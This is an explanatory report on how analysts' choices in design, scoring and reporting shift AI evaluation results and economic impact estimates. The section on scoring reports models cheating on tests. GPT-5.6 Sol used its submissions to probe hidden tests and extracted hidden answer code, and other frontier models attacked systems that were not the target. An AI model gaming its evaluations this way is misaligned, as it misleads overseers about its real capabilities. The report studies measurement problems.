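# Analyst degrees of freedom in AI evaluations and impact estimates

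## What analyst degrees of freedom are

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, used a set of software tasks to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human. From the same runs, METR estimated about 11 hours when it counted the model's cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

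The scoring rule in that case is an analyst degree of freedom, which is a defensible choice in design, scoring, analysis or reporting that the data do not settle and that can change a conclusion. The older name, "researcher degrees of freedom", comes from a psychology paper, *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011). It has little to do with the "degrees of freedom" that statisticians count in a t-test. A specification is one complete set of such choices, leading from the raw data to one result. Two careful analysts with the same data and different specifications can reach different answers without either making a mistake. The problem affects estimates of what AI will do to jobs and growth at least as much as it affects measurements of what an AI system can do.

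### Sampling error, fraud and the wrong test

Sampling error comes from chance in which questions are picked. An evaluator who tests a model on 200 questions would have got a slightly different score on another 200, and this difference shrinks as the number of questions grows. Adding questions doesn't remove the difference between the scores produced by two scoring rules. It only lets the evaluator estimate each score more precisely.

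Fraud means inventing or altering data, or otherwise setting out to deceive. Analysts can go badly wrong without any of that. Simmons and colleagues blame two things, ambiguity about the best choice and the wish for a significant result, and they expressly leave malice out. Gelman (2018) warns against dwelling on misdeeds at all. If critics talk mostly of cheating, honest scientists with flawed methods get treated as cheats, while others who know they have not cheated conclude that their work is fine. (The cheating in the METR case was the model's, not the evaluator's.)

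A test can also measure the wrong thing, which is a problem of validity. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) discusses a paper on men's upper-body strength and political attitudes whose researchers had measured arm circumference, mostly in students. Even if every analysis of those measurements gave the same result, the claim about strength could still be false. In AI work, validity is harder to separate from analyst degrees of freedom, because the analyst often has to choose how to define what is being measured. For example, the number of workers "exposed" to AI depends on how the analyst defines exposure.

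### P-hacking and the garden of forking paths

Much of the early work on the subject concerned the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Many fields call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so they accept a false positive in one of every twenty tests where there is no effect. P-hacking means trying analyses until one gives a p-value below the threshold.

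In roughly 30 psychology articles, Simmons and colleagues found that some researchers discarded reaction times as "too fast" below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, while others discarded the fastest 2.5%. None of these cut-offs is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one gives the result they want. To see how much such freedom matters, Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments in which no effect existed, starting with two groups of 20 observations and allowing the researcher four flexible choices. They counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses was significant across 15,000 simulated samples.

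| Flexible choice | False positives at p < 0.05 | False positives at p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Test two related outcomes and their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Control for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| The first two choices together | 14.4% | 3.3% |
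| The first three together | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four together | 60.7% | 21.5% |

Each choice alone roughly doubles the error rate. All four together make a false finding more likely than not, and even at the stricter threshold of 0.01, the rate is more than twenty times too high. The 60.7% is the rate for a researcher who uses all four freedoms and reports any success, so it shows what the customs of the time permitted, not how often psychologists were wrong. But at least one of the four habits was common. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data after looking at interim results. Simmons and colleagues also used freedoms of this sort to get a significant result from a real experiment on 20 students, which appeared to show that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half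 younger.

The simulated researcher runs several tests and picks one. Gelman and Loken use the term "garden of forking paths" for a problem that can arise even when a researcher runs only one test. Suppose *y* is the data and φ is the analyst's choices. In a pre-registered study, the researchers record their plan before seeing any results, so φ is fixed and the test is T(*y*; φ). A p-hacker computes T(*y*; φ₁), T(*y*; φ₂) and so on, and reports the best. In the garden of forking paths, a researcher computes only T(*y*; φ(*y*)), but would have made different choices if the data had been different.

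Gelman and Loken give the example of a researcher who expects Democrats to do better on a maths test when the problems concern health care, and Republicans to do better when they concern the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men may be more ideological. If it had appeared only among women, the researcher could have explained that women may be more sensitive to context. The researcher runs one test, on the pattern that appeared, and can truthfully say there was only one analysis. That doesn't make the p-value valid, because a p-value concerns what would happen over repeated data sets. Gelman (2016) argues in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* that a valid p-value requires knowing which analyses the researcher would have run had the data been different. He and Loken came to regret the term "p-hacking", and even "researcher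 degrees of freedom", because both suggest that the researcher consciously searched for a result.

They add that forking paths do the most harm where effects and samples are small and measurements are noisy. In AI evaluations, a model that solves nearly every task its predecessor failed will look better under any sensible scoring rule, but the ranking of two models a point apart may well depend on which rule the analyst chooses.

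### The spread that a confidence interval leaves out

AI evaluations rarely depend on a p-value. Evaluators usually report a score or an estimate, sometimes with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. That guarantee holds only for a single specification. METR's interval around its 11-hour figure ran from 5 to 40 hours, and the 270-hour figure, which came from the same runs under a different specification, is far outside it.

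The arithmetic behind this is simple. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, splits the variance of an average score into the parts that come from each element of the test. Without the interaction terms, and in simplified notation, it looks like this:

Var(score) = σ²(items) / N + σ²(prompts) / V + σ²(judges) / M

Here N is the number of test items, V the number of prompt wordings and M the number of judges, the models that grade the answers. The usual interval reflects only the first term. With one prompt and one judge, V and M equal 1, and adding test items doesn't shrink the last two terms. The interval narrows around a value specific to that prompt and judge, so a larger test makes it miss the broader target more often. In Messing's applications to safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors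 were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. An interval that accounted for the omitted choices would be about 2.1 to 3.3 times as wide.

Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) named this kind of spread in *Nonstandard Errors*. A nonstandard error describes how an estimate varies among researchers analyzing the same sample, whereas a standard error describes how it would vary among samples if the analysis stayed the same. They measure the nonstandard error as the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates. It is zero if everyone agrees on one path as the most reasonable. They had 164 teams test the same hypotheses on the same stock-index futures data. For the yearly change in market efficiency, the nonstandard error was 6.7 percentage points, compared with the 3.4 points that a typical team's standard error would imply.

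Nonstandard errors have a weaker foundation than standard errors. Probability theory describes how random samples vary, but analysts are not a random sample from any particular population. A nonstandard error therefore depends on which analysts took part or, when one analyst runs many specifications, on which specifications that analyst thought defensible. It is better to read it as a rough measure of disagreement than as a margin of error.

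In the best-known demonstration, *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. All the teams had the same records, covering 2,053 players and 146,028 pairings of a player with a referee. Their estimated odds ratios, where 1 means equal odds and 2 means double the odds for dark-skinned players, ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant positive effect and nine found no significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. None of the other factors examined, which were the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and their peers' ratings of the analyses, explained much of the variation. One team reported an interval of 1.01 to 1.05 and another reported 1.70 to 1.72, so a reader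 who assumed that either interval covered all the uncertainty would have ruled out the other.

People sometimes overstate this result. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, describe the conclusions as ranging to a significant negative effect, but no team found one. The estimate of 2.93 had an interval from 0.11 to 78.66, which makes it nearly uninformative, and 19 of the 29 estimates lay between 1.2 and 1.5. The question was also loose, because it could refer to a plain difference in red-card rates or to referee bias, which call for different control variables. Some of the spread probably reflects teams answering different questions.

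### Where the choices arise in AI work

In an evaluation of an AI model, the choices come roughly in this order:

1. Tasks. The evaluator decides which tasks stand for the ability in question, and which people, if any, provide the human comparison.
2. Setup. This covers the version of the model, the harness (the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during the test) and the elicitation, meaning the effort spent on drawing out its best performance through prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget.
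3. Scoring. Someone has to say what counts as success, what to do with cheating, refusals and crashed runs, and whether the grader is an answer key, a person or an LLM judge, a language model that grades the answers of other models. Then the scores need combining.
4. Curve. To get from scores to a time horizon or a trend, the evaluator picks the shape of a curve and the models that go into it.
5. Threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards. The evaluator decides what evidence would show that a model has reached it. Sometimes that evidence is an uplift trial, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without AI help, and the trial brings a further set of choices with it.

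An estimate of economic impact starts from jobs instead of test items:

1. Exposure. The analyst judges which tasks AI could speed up by a set amount, usually halving the time at equal quality. This is not a forecast of job loss.
2. Adoption. Of the exposed tasks, employers will hand only some to AI, and the analyst assumes how many and how soon.
3. Cost saving. Each of those tasks becomes cheaper by some percentage, which the analyst may take from a handful of experiments.
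4. Elasticity of substitution. This number says how easily one input to production, such as labour, can replace another, such as computing power. It governs how far savings on some tasks can raise output when other tasks still need people.

A single item on the second list can reverse a comparison. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) builds an index of exposure to AI for 18,796 occupation-task pairs. The index needs a weight for tasks that AI could speed up only with software or integration that does not yet exist, and the usual choice is one half. After calibration to observed use of Claude, the index shows fewer exposed workers than the standard 2023 benchmark if the weight is one half, but more if it is zero. Data cannot settle the weight, because it depends on how much unrealised potential should count today.

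The choices also multiply, so three options at each of the five steps of an evaluation make 243 specifications. A multiverse analysis runs every combination of a stated set of defensible choices. A specification curve plots the results of many specifications in order of size, with the choices shown underneath. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, drew one for 2,430 specifications of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of a number seen beforehand to pull a later estimate towards it. The results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a paper that selected one specification could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. Some of that range is not a measurement problem, because the specifications differed in model family and question content, and it would be a finding if one model anchored and another did not.

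### Why AI work is prone to the problem

Psychologists have to recruit and pay more people to try another version of an experiment. Vaccaro points out that another run with an AI agent takes seconds and costs pennies, while the number of defensible set-ups stays very large. Whole analyses have become cheap too. Gao and Xiao had 150 AI agents analyse one financial data set in three rounds for $1,558, whereas Menkveld and colleagues estimated that their project took about 27 years of human labour. Cheap reruns make it easy to search for a welcome answer, and just as easy to run all the specifications and publish every result. Long agentic tasks and trials with human participants are still expensive, so cost still limits how often they can be rerun.

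Reporting standards are new, and an author can present one prompt without mentioning the dozens tried before it, or one model without the two others that behaved differently. Readers can't tell from the published paper that anything was left out. Messing looked at ten benchmarks and found none that separated out the variance due to prompts, to their interactions with other parts of the test, or to temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is.

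The results also matter to people with money or policy at stake. Companies advertise benchmark scores, and whether a model is judged to have crossed a capability threshold can determine which safeguards it needs before release. Mouchel and colleagues note that the OECD, the International Labour Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum all rely on task-based exposure measures to describe which workers AI may affect. Simmons and colleagues cite a large literature on people's tendency to interpret ambiguous information in their own favour, so such high stakes can bias an analyst's choices even when they are made in good faith. Outside evaluators are not fully shielded from these pressures either. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before it was published. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but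 also that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

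## Choosing the tasks, the human comparison and the model setup

Evaluators make many choices before a model gives its first answer. In autumn 2025, two groups published benchmarks, or standard tests, of economically valuable work, with very different results. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, reported that the best model matched or outperformed a professional on 47.6% of tasks. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, reported that the best AI agent did so on 2.5% of projects. The first group works at OpenAI, the second mostly at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. The choice of models doesn't explain the gap, because both groups tested OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index.

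### Which tasks count

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Professionals wrote them, based on their own work | Mostly past projects that freelancers sold to the researchers |
| Number | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 240, of which 10 are public |
| Usual output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| Mean human time | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
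| What counts as a pass | An expert prefers the model's work to the professional's, or calls a tie | The work matches the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The February scores come from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison for the research group Epoch AI. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly since then. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, against 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the best score is now close to where GDPval's started. Recent GDPval results are harder to compare. The firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, in which an AI judge compares models with each other. It gave Claude Fable 5.1 a rating of 1,853 in September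 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but this rating can't be converted into a share of tasks done as well as a professional.

The gap probably has more to do with the kind of output than with task size. Models did win less often on longer tasks in GDPval, but on the Remote Labor Index their success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the human time increased, according to the Center for AI Safety's mid-2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. For GDPval, OpenAI chose high-earning occupations in which at least 60% of tasks are digital, and Brand and Burnham describe the result as mostly research and writing. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues started from the freelance platform Upwork's 64 job categories. They dropped work that involves dealing with a client or a team, and work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web viewer, such as back-end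 programming. That left 43 eligible categories, of which 23 remained after they collected and reviewed projects. The final set included a lot of multimedia work, at which models were weak. Both sets of exclusions are reasonable, but only GDPval's favoured the models.

Context explains less of the gap than one might expect, because both benchmarks give the model all the context it needs. Supplying that context does affect how well either score predicts performance in a real job, where people spend time finding out what the task is. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

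The two pass standards are also more similar than they look, since both use a professional's work as the bar. A lower bar would have greatly raised GPT-5's pass rate on GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-rate tasks that GPT-5 had lost, and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". GPT-5 failed to win on about 61% of tasks, so bad or catastrophic work made up at most 18% of its output (0.61 × 0.29). If its winning entries were also usable, at least 82% of its work was fit for use, compared with the 39% that beat the professional.

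GDPval is the better choice for breadth, but most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index are ones that real clients paid for. Neither covers a whole job. A reader can usually learn more about what a benchmark covers from its list of exclusions than from its name.

### What counts as finished work

Programming benchmarks usually use automatic tests to grade solutions. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from open-source software projects, and a model passes if its patch (a proposed change to the code) makes the project's tests succeed. The people who maintain such projects apply a stricter standard, and may reject a patch that passes every test if it is clumsy or breaks something the tests don't cover.

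METR (2026) measured the difference by asking four active maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-generated patches as if deciding whether to add them to the project. For each patch they rejected, the maintainers also had to say whether it failed at its main purpose, broke other code or was poorly written. According to a summary on daily.dev, their acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score, and they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. LeadDev gives a range of half to two-thirds, depending on the model.

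Maintainers are inconsistent and sometimes reject good human work, so METR also had them review human-written patches and adjusted the models' acceptance rates accordingly. Suppose they accept 70% of human patches and 35% of a model's. The model's adjusted rate is then 50% (35/70), because some rejections reflect the reviewers' habits. Few evaluations include this check, but it is worth asking for wherever people judge AI output.

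The study covered only three projects and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers were also judging first drafts, whereas a human contributor would normally get to revise. Automatic tests remain the better choice for cheap, repeatable comparisons between models, but a pass rate of 60% doesn't mean that a project could use 60% of the patches. The company Cognition has tried to combine automatic tests with maintainers' judgment in its FrontierCode benchmark. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each building tasks for the benchmark and writing down what they would require before merging.

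Results also depend on whether analysts give partial credit. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. An honest report could put the score at 65% or at zero. Hong and colleagues also removed a simple charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 could already do it most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing the task keeps the test difficult but leaves a success out of the results.

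### Which people the model is compared with

Whether a model has reached "human level" depends on which humans it is compared with. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, specialists answering in their own field score about 65% and experts from other fields score 34%, according to CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmarks. A model at 50% would be well above the non-specialists and well below the specialists. The best models now score above 90%, so the choice no longer matters on this test, but it still does on harder ones. Experienced professionals are the right comparison for someone deciding whether AI can replace them, and novices are the right one for someone worried about what AI lets unskilled people do.

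For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with 14 years of experience on average and accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. A tie with these professionals is therefore stronger evidence of a model's ability than a tie with typical workers. However, they estimated the cost of the human work using the median wage for each occupation, which they say probably understates what such experts charge.

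Human baselines can easily leave out failed attempts. Each Remote Labor Index project comes with a freelancer's successful deliverable, so humans score 100% by design, though real freelancers sometimes disappoint their clients. Leaving out failures also makes people look faster. Suppose ten people try a task, and six finish in 5 hours each while four give up after 10 hours. The average for those who finished is 5 hours, but the group spent 70 hours to get six results, or nearly 12 hours per result. The 5-hour average is suitable for estimating how long a competent person needs, while the 12-hour figure is more relevant to an employer who also has to pay for failed attempts.

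How workers are paid also affects how long they take. People on an hourly rate have little reason to hurry, while a bonus for speed may make them careless. Both benchmarks rely largely on times that workers reported themselves. Other professionals checked those times for GDPval, and Brand and Burnham note that the freelancers' hours track what they earned, which is some reassurance. Even so, Patwardhan and colleagues give the mean for the 220 public tasks as 404 minutes in one place and 9.49 hours in another, with a median of 5 hours. Readers should check who did the timing and whether the figure is a mean or a median, especially where the times are used to estimate a time horizon. Some evaluators don't use time at all. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with people by how many actions each needed to complete a level of an unfamiliar game.

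The evaluator also has to decide whether human time spent checking the model's work counts. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time for a professional who tries the model once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the time the model takes, R the time to review its work, w the model's win rate and H the time the professional needs alone. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109, w was 0.39 and H was 404, which gives about 360 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than a professional if only its own working time counts, and 1.12 times faster once review and repairs are included. With the older GPT-4o, whose win rate was 12.5%, the professional would have finished sooner without the model. The calculation disadvantages AI in one respect, because it adds no review time for human work, which normally needs checking too.

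### How the model is run

A model's score depends partly on the setup used to test it. Buntz (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that carried the model's hidden reasoning over from one step to the next. The standard harness is fairer for ranking developers because they all use the same one, but the adapter result better shows what Astra can do.

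Giving a model more tools doesn't always raise its score. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 scored 1.7% with a command line and 0.8% with a full desktop. Mazeika and colleagues put the higher figure in their main table and the comparison in an appendix. The difference is about two of the 240 projects, so it is weak evidence about which setup is better.

Prompts also affect scores. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting, the share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. They also tried generating four versions and having another copy of GPT-5 pick the best. If a model succeeds 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The model's score reaches 76%, however, only if a successful attempt is picked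 whenever there is one. A report should therefore say how many attempts the model had and how the evaluator chose among them.

Budgets are harder to compare. According to Brand and Burnham, the first Remote Labor Index runs had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software installed. The team had already relaxed both limits before Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4%. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a graphics processor where needed and a second agent that criticised the first one's work. The best published score rose from 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Some of that rise is progress in the models and some may come from the setup, but readers can't separate the two using the published scores, because the older models were tested with older setups. It is better, though more expensive, to retest models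 after such a change. Epoch AI did this with key models after a similar overhaul in February 2026, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now shows only the new results by default.

Even within the new setup, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while the other models had $50. The Center explained that Fable 5 costs more per token (the small units of text that models read and write) and would have run out of money on most projects under the lower cap. Giving the models an equal chance to finish suits a comparison of ability, but a buyer comparing value for money would want equal budgets.

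The company that hosts the model can matter most. Several firms may offer the same open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, through their programming interfaces, or APIs. Epoch AI found that GLM-4.6 scored anywhere from under 40% to about 80% on GPQA Diamond, depending on the provider. Chance can't explain this range, since the sampling error on 198 questions is only about 7 points either way. Epoch AI considers bugs and instability at providers the largest source of evaluation errors, particularly for new models. Much of the spread is therefore due to malfunctions, which no analyst would defend. But an evaluator who tries only one provider can't see the spread, so a low score for a new open-weight model deserves suspicion until someone reproduces it with another provider.

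It is sometimes unclear which model produced the answers in a test. Claude Fable 5 declines some questions for safety reasons and can pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus answered the questions it declined, and much lower when refusals counted as failures. The first result describes the product as customers get it.

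This does not mean that published scores are generally inflated. When Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA results with its own runs, most agreed closely. But GPQA is a short multiple-choice test, and the setup can affect scores much more on long agentic tasks.

### The mix of items

Even after the tasks are written and the setup is fixed, the share of questions from each subject can decide which model scores higher. Suppose one model scores 80% in maths and 50% in law, and another scores 65% in maths and 70% in law. If the test is divided equally between the subjects, the second model leads by 67.5% to 65%. If 70% of the questions are maths, the first leads by 71% to 66.5%.

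Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2025) built *BenchHub* to make this visible. They sorted about 303,000 questions from 38 benchmarks by subject and other categories, so that users could assemble a test for their own purpose. Models' results differed markedly between subjects, so the ranking changed with the mix of subjects. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 came first overall and for every type of file, but GPT-5 did best where the output was plain text, so a version with enough plain-text tasks would have ranked GPT-5 first.

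Existing benchmarks cover the economy too unevenly for tasks to be weighted by their share of it. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, which itself makes benchmarks, covers 29 benchmarks and reports that only 208 of 923 US occupations had even one task with five or more test prompts. Those 208 include 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 in healthcare practice. Equal weights are simple and hard to manipulate, while weights based on wages or hours are closer to what an economist wants. Scores by category are useful under either scheme, because if the leader changes from one category to the next, the overall ranking mostly reflects the weights.

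### Maximum effort or typical use

How hard an evaluator should push a model depends on the purpose. To estimate the most harm a model could do, the evaluator should push as hard as possible. Someone who misuses a model can try many times and borrow other people's tricks, so an evaluator who stops early may declare a dangerous model safe. The main objection is that there is always another prompt or a larger budget to try. A workable answer is to match the resources of the people who might misuse the model, whether a criminal with a laptop or a state laboratory, and then add a margin for the methods they will discover after release.

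Forecasts of economic impact need results from a setup closer to ordinary use. The median Remote Labor Index project cost $200 when a freelancer did it. An agent that uses its full $150 allowance and then needs an hour of checking may save nothing, even if the client accepts the work. But a forecast based only on current use will probably be too low, because today's elaborate setup may be the default next year. A forecaster looking more than a few months ahead should therefore ask for results from both setups.

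The most useful scores a report can include are those at several levels of reasoning effort. When Patwardhan and colleagues ran GPT-5 and the older o3 at low, medium and high effort, performance improved with each increase. If a score is still rising at the highest setting tested, it is a lower bound on what the model can do, and a safety assessment would be wrong to treat it as the maximum.

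## Scoring answers and combining scores

After the runs, the evaluator has to decide how to score each one and how to combine hundreds of scores into a single figure. One such decision accounts for the gap between the 11-hour and 270-hour estimates in METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Runs in which the model cheated

METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It estimated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

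| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so it was not a neutral choice. The top of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

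Each way of scoring runs in which a model cheated rests on a different assumption about how it would have done without cheating. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves 4 honestly, fails 4 and cheats on 12. Its success rate is 20% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure (4/20), 50% if the evaluator discards those runs (4/8) and 80% if the evaluator counts cheating as success (16/20). The model's honest success rate is 20% only if it would have failed all 12 tasks without cheating, and 80% only if it would have solved them all. It is 50% only if the model would have done as well on those 12 as on the other 8, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it can't find an honest solution. If the evaluator caught all the cheating, the honest success rate is between 20% and 80%.

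METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. The highest, 270 hours, was also extrapolated well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Transformer's news report on the evaluation, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, describes a set of over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

METR based its conclusions on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It therefore did not think that the model could fully automate AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. This was probably the best reading available, but OpenAI supplied the scores, and a trend is poor evidence against a sudden jump. METR (2026) faced the same difficulty later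 in the year, when it relied mainly on one research task and on information from Anthropic to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.2. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to delegate work, because a solution that games the tests is no use to them. It is less suitable for a safety assessment, since a model that took a shortcut may have been able to do the task properly. A better option is to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. METR thinks that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might help too. But rerunning long tasks is expensive, and the model may find new loopholes.

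All of this depends on detecting the cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in runs of its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or against its rules, such as attacking a system that isn't the target. All five models tested tried to cheat in some runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitoring model can miss cases. Asking the tested models wasn't a reliable check, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. Evaluators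 who skip such checks are in effect choosing to count undetected cheating as success.

### Language models as judges

Many tasks have no answer key, so evaluators use an LLM judge to grade the responses. There are many reasonable ways to write the judge's instructions. In October 2026, *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) tested how much the instructions matter and how consistently a judge grades the same responses under the same instructions.

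Yorke took 500 coding and mathematics prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark and used the same two answers to each throughout, one from GPT-4.1 mini and one from o3-mini. GPT-4.1 judged every pair twice, once in each order, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts to get a win for one model or a tie. Yorke tested eight sets of judging instructions, which combined three choices: Arena-Hard's usual criteria or ones that put accuracy first, reasoning before the verdict or a verdict alone, and a description of the task as coding assistance or no description. Yorke ran each setup at least twice, with the judge's temperature at zero to minimise randomness.

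| Change from the default setup | Change in total score (out of 100) | Pairs with a different outcome | Excess over unchanged reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a rerun | About 1 point | 21.2% | |
| Describe the task as coding assistance | +0.47 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Put accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Ask for a bare verdict | −4.09 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |

The last column subtracts the average percentage of outcomes that changed when each setup was rerun. For the bare verdict, rerunning changed 21.2% of outcomes in the default setup and 5.6% in the new one, an average of 13.4%, so the excess is 41.6 − 13.4 = 28.2 percentage points.

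A fifth of the outcomes can change while the total hardly moves, because the changes go in both directions. Between the first two default runs, 105 pairs changed outcome, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini, for a net shift of seven pairs. If each change is equally likely to favour either model, the net shift from *n* changes is typically around √*n*, or about ten for 105 changes. On a larger benchmark, the net shift is a smaller share of the total, but the share of individual verdicts that change stays the same.

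This instability, then, may not matter much for a comparison of two models. It matters more on a crowded leaderboard: three identical runs placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 models, because several of its neighbours were within about two points of it. It matters a great deal when individual verdicts are used, for example to flag responses for safety review, check whether an update has broken something or label data for training another model, because only 26% of pairs kept the same outcome in all 17 runs.

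Yorke's finding that a fifth of verdicts changed does not show how often LLM judges in general change their verdicts. Yorke deliberately chose two models with nearly equal scores, and most of the instability was in close calls. A rerun changed 43% of outcomes where the default judge had rated the answers equal, but only about 5% where it had rated one clearly better. Yorke also cites a study of four other judges in which reruns changed between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts.

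The most consistent judge isn't necessarily the best. The judge that gave bare verdicts was far more consistent than the default, but it called a tie on 43.5% of pairs, compared with 18.5% for the default. A judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent but useless for comparing answers. Yorke had almost no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so the experiment can't show which setup was more accurate.

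Random changes of this kind largely cancel out, but a change that makes a judge stricter shifts the total. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) found large shifts on HarmBench, a safety benchmark of 400 harmful requests. Six models answered every request, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each response gave specific, usable help. Zhang wrote 12 versions of the judge's prompt, all with the same definition of harm. Some told the judge to assess each claim separately, others asked for an overall verdict, and some gave the judge the role of an expert.

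The harmful-response rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 percentage points (95% interval 20.4 to 28.7). Rewording the prompt while keeping its structure and the expert role constant moved the rate by up to 20.1 points. One of the three wordings, which in some versions described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist", produced higher rates than the others for most models.

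The average range across the six models was 13.4 points, but for GPT-4.1 it was only 2.1. DeepSeek V3 was always the least safe, and MiniMax M2 was nearly always the safest. The order in between was much less stable, with GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often swapping places. Such a benchmark is probably reliable for picking out a clearly unsafe model, but a pass mark of, say, 20% would have passed or failed DeepSeek V3 depending on the wording.

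The range also varied by type of harm. It was 39.6 points for copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the benchmark, and no more than 5.4 points for any other category. But the 4.3-point range for chemical and biological requests is large relative to their average harmful rate of 5.5%.

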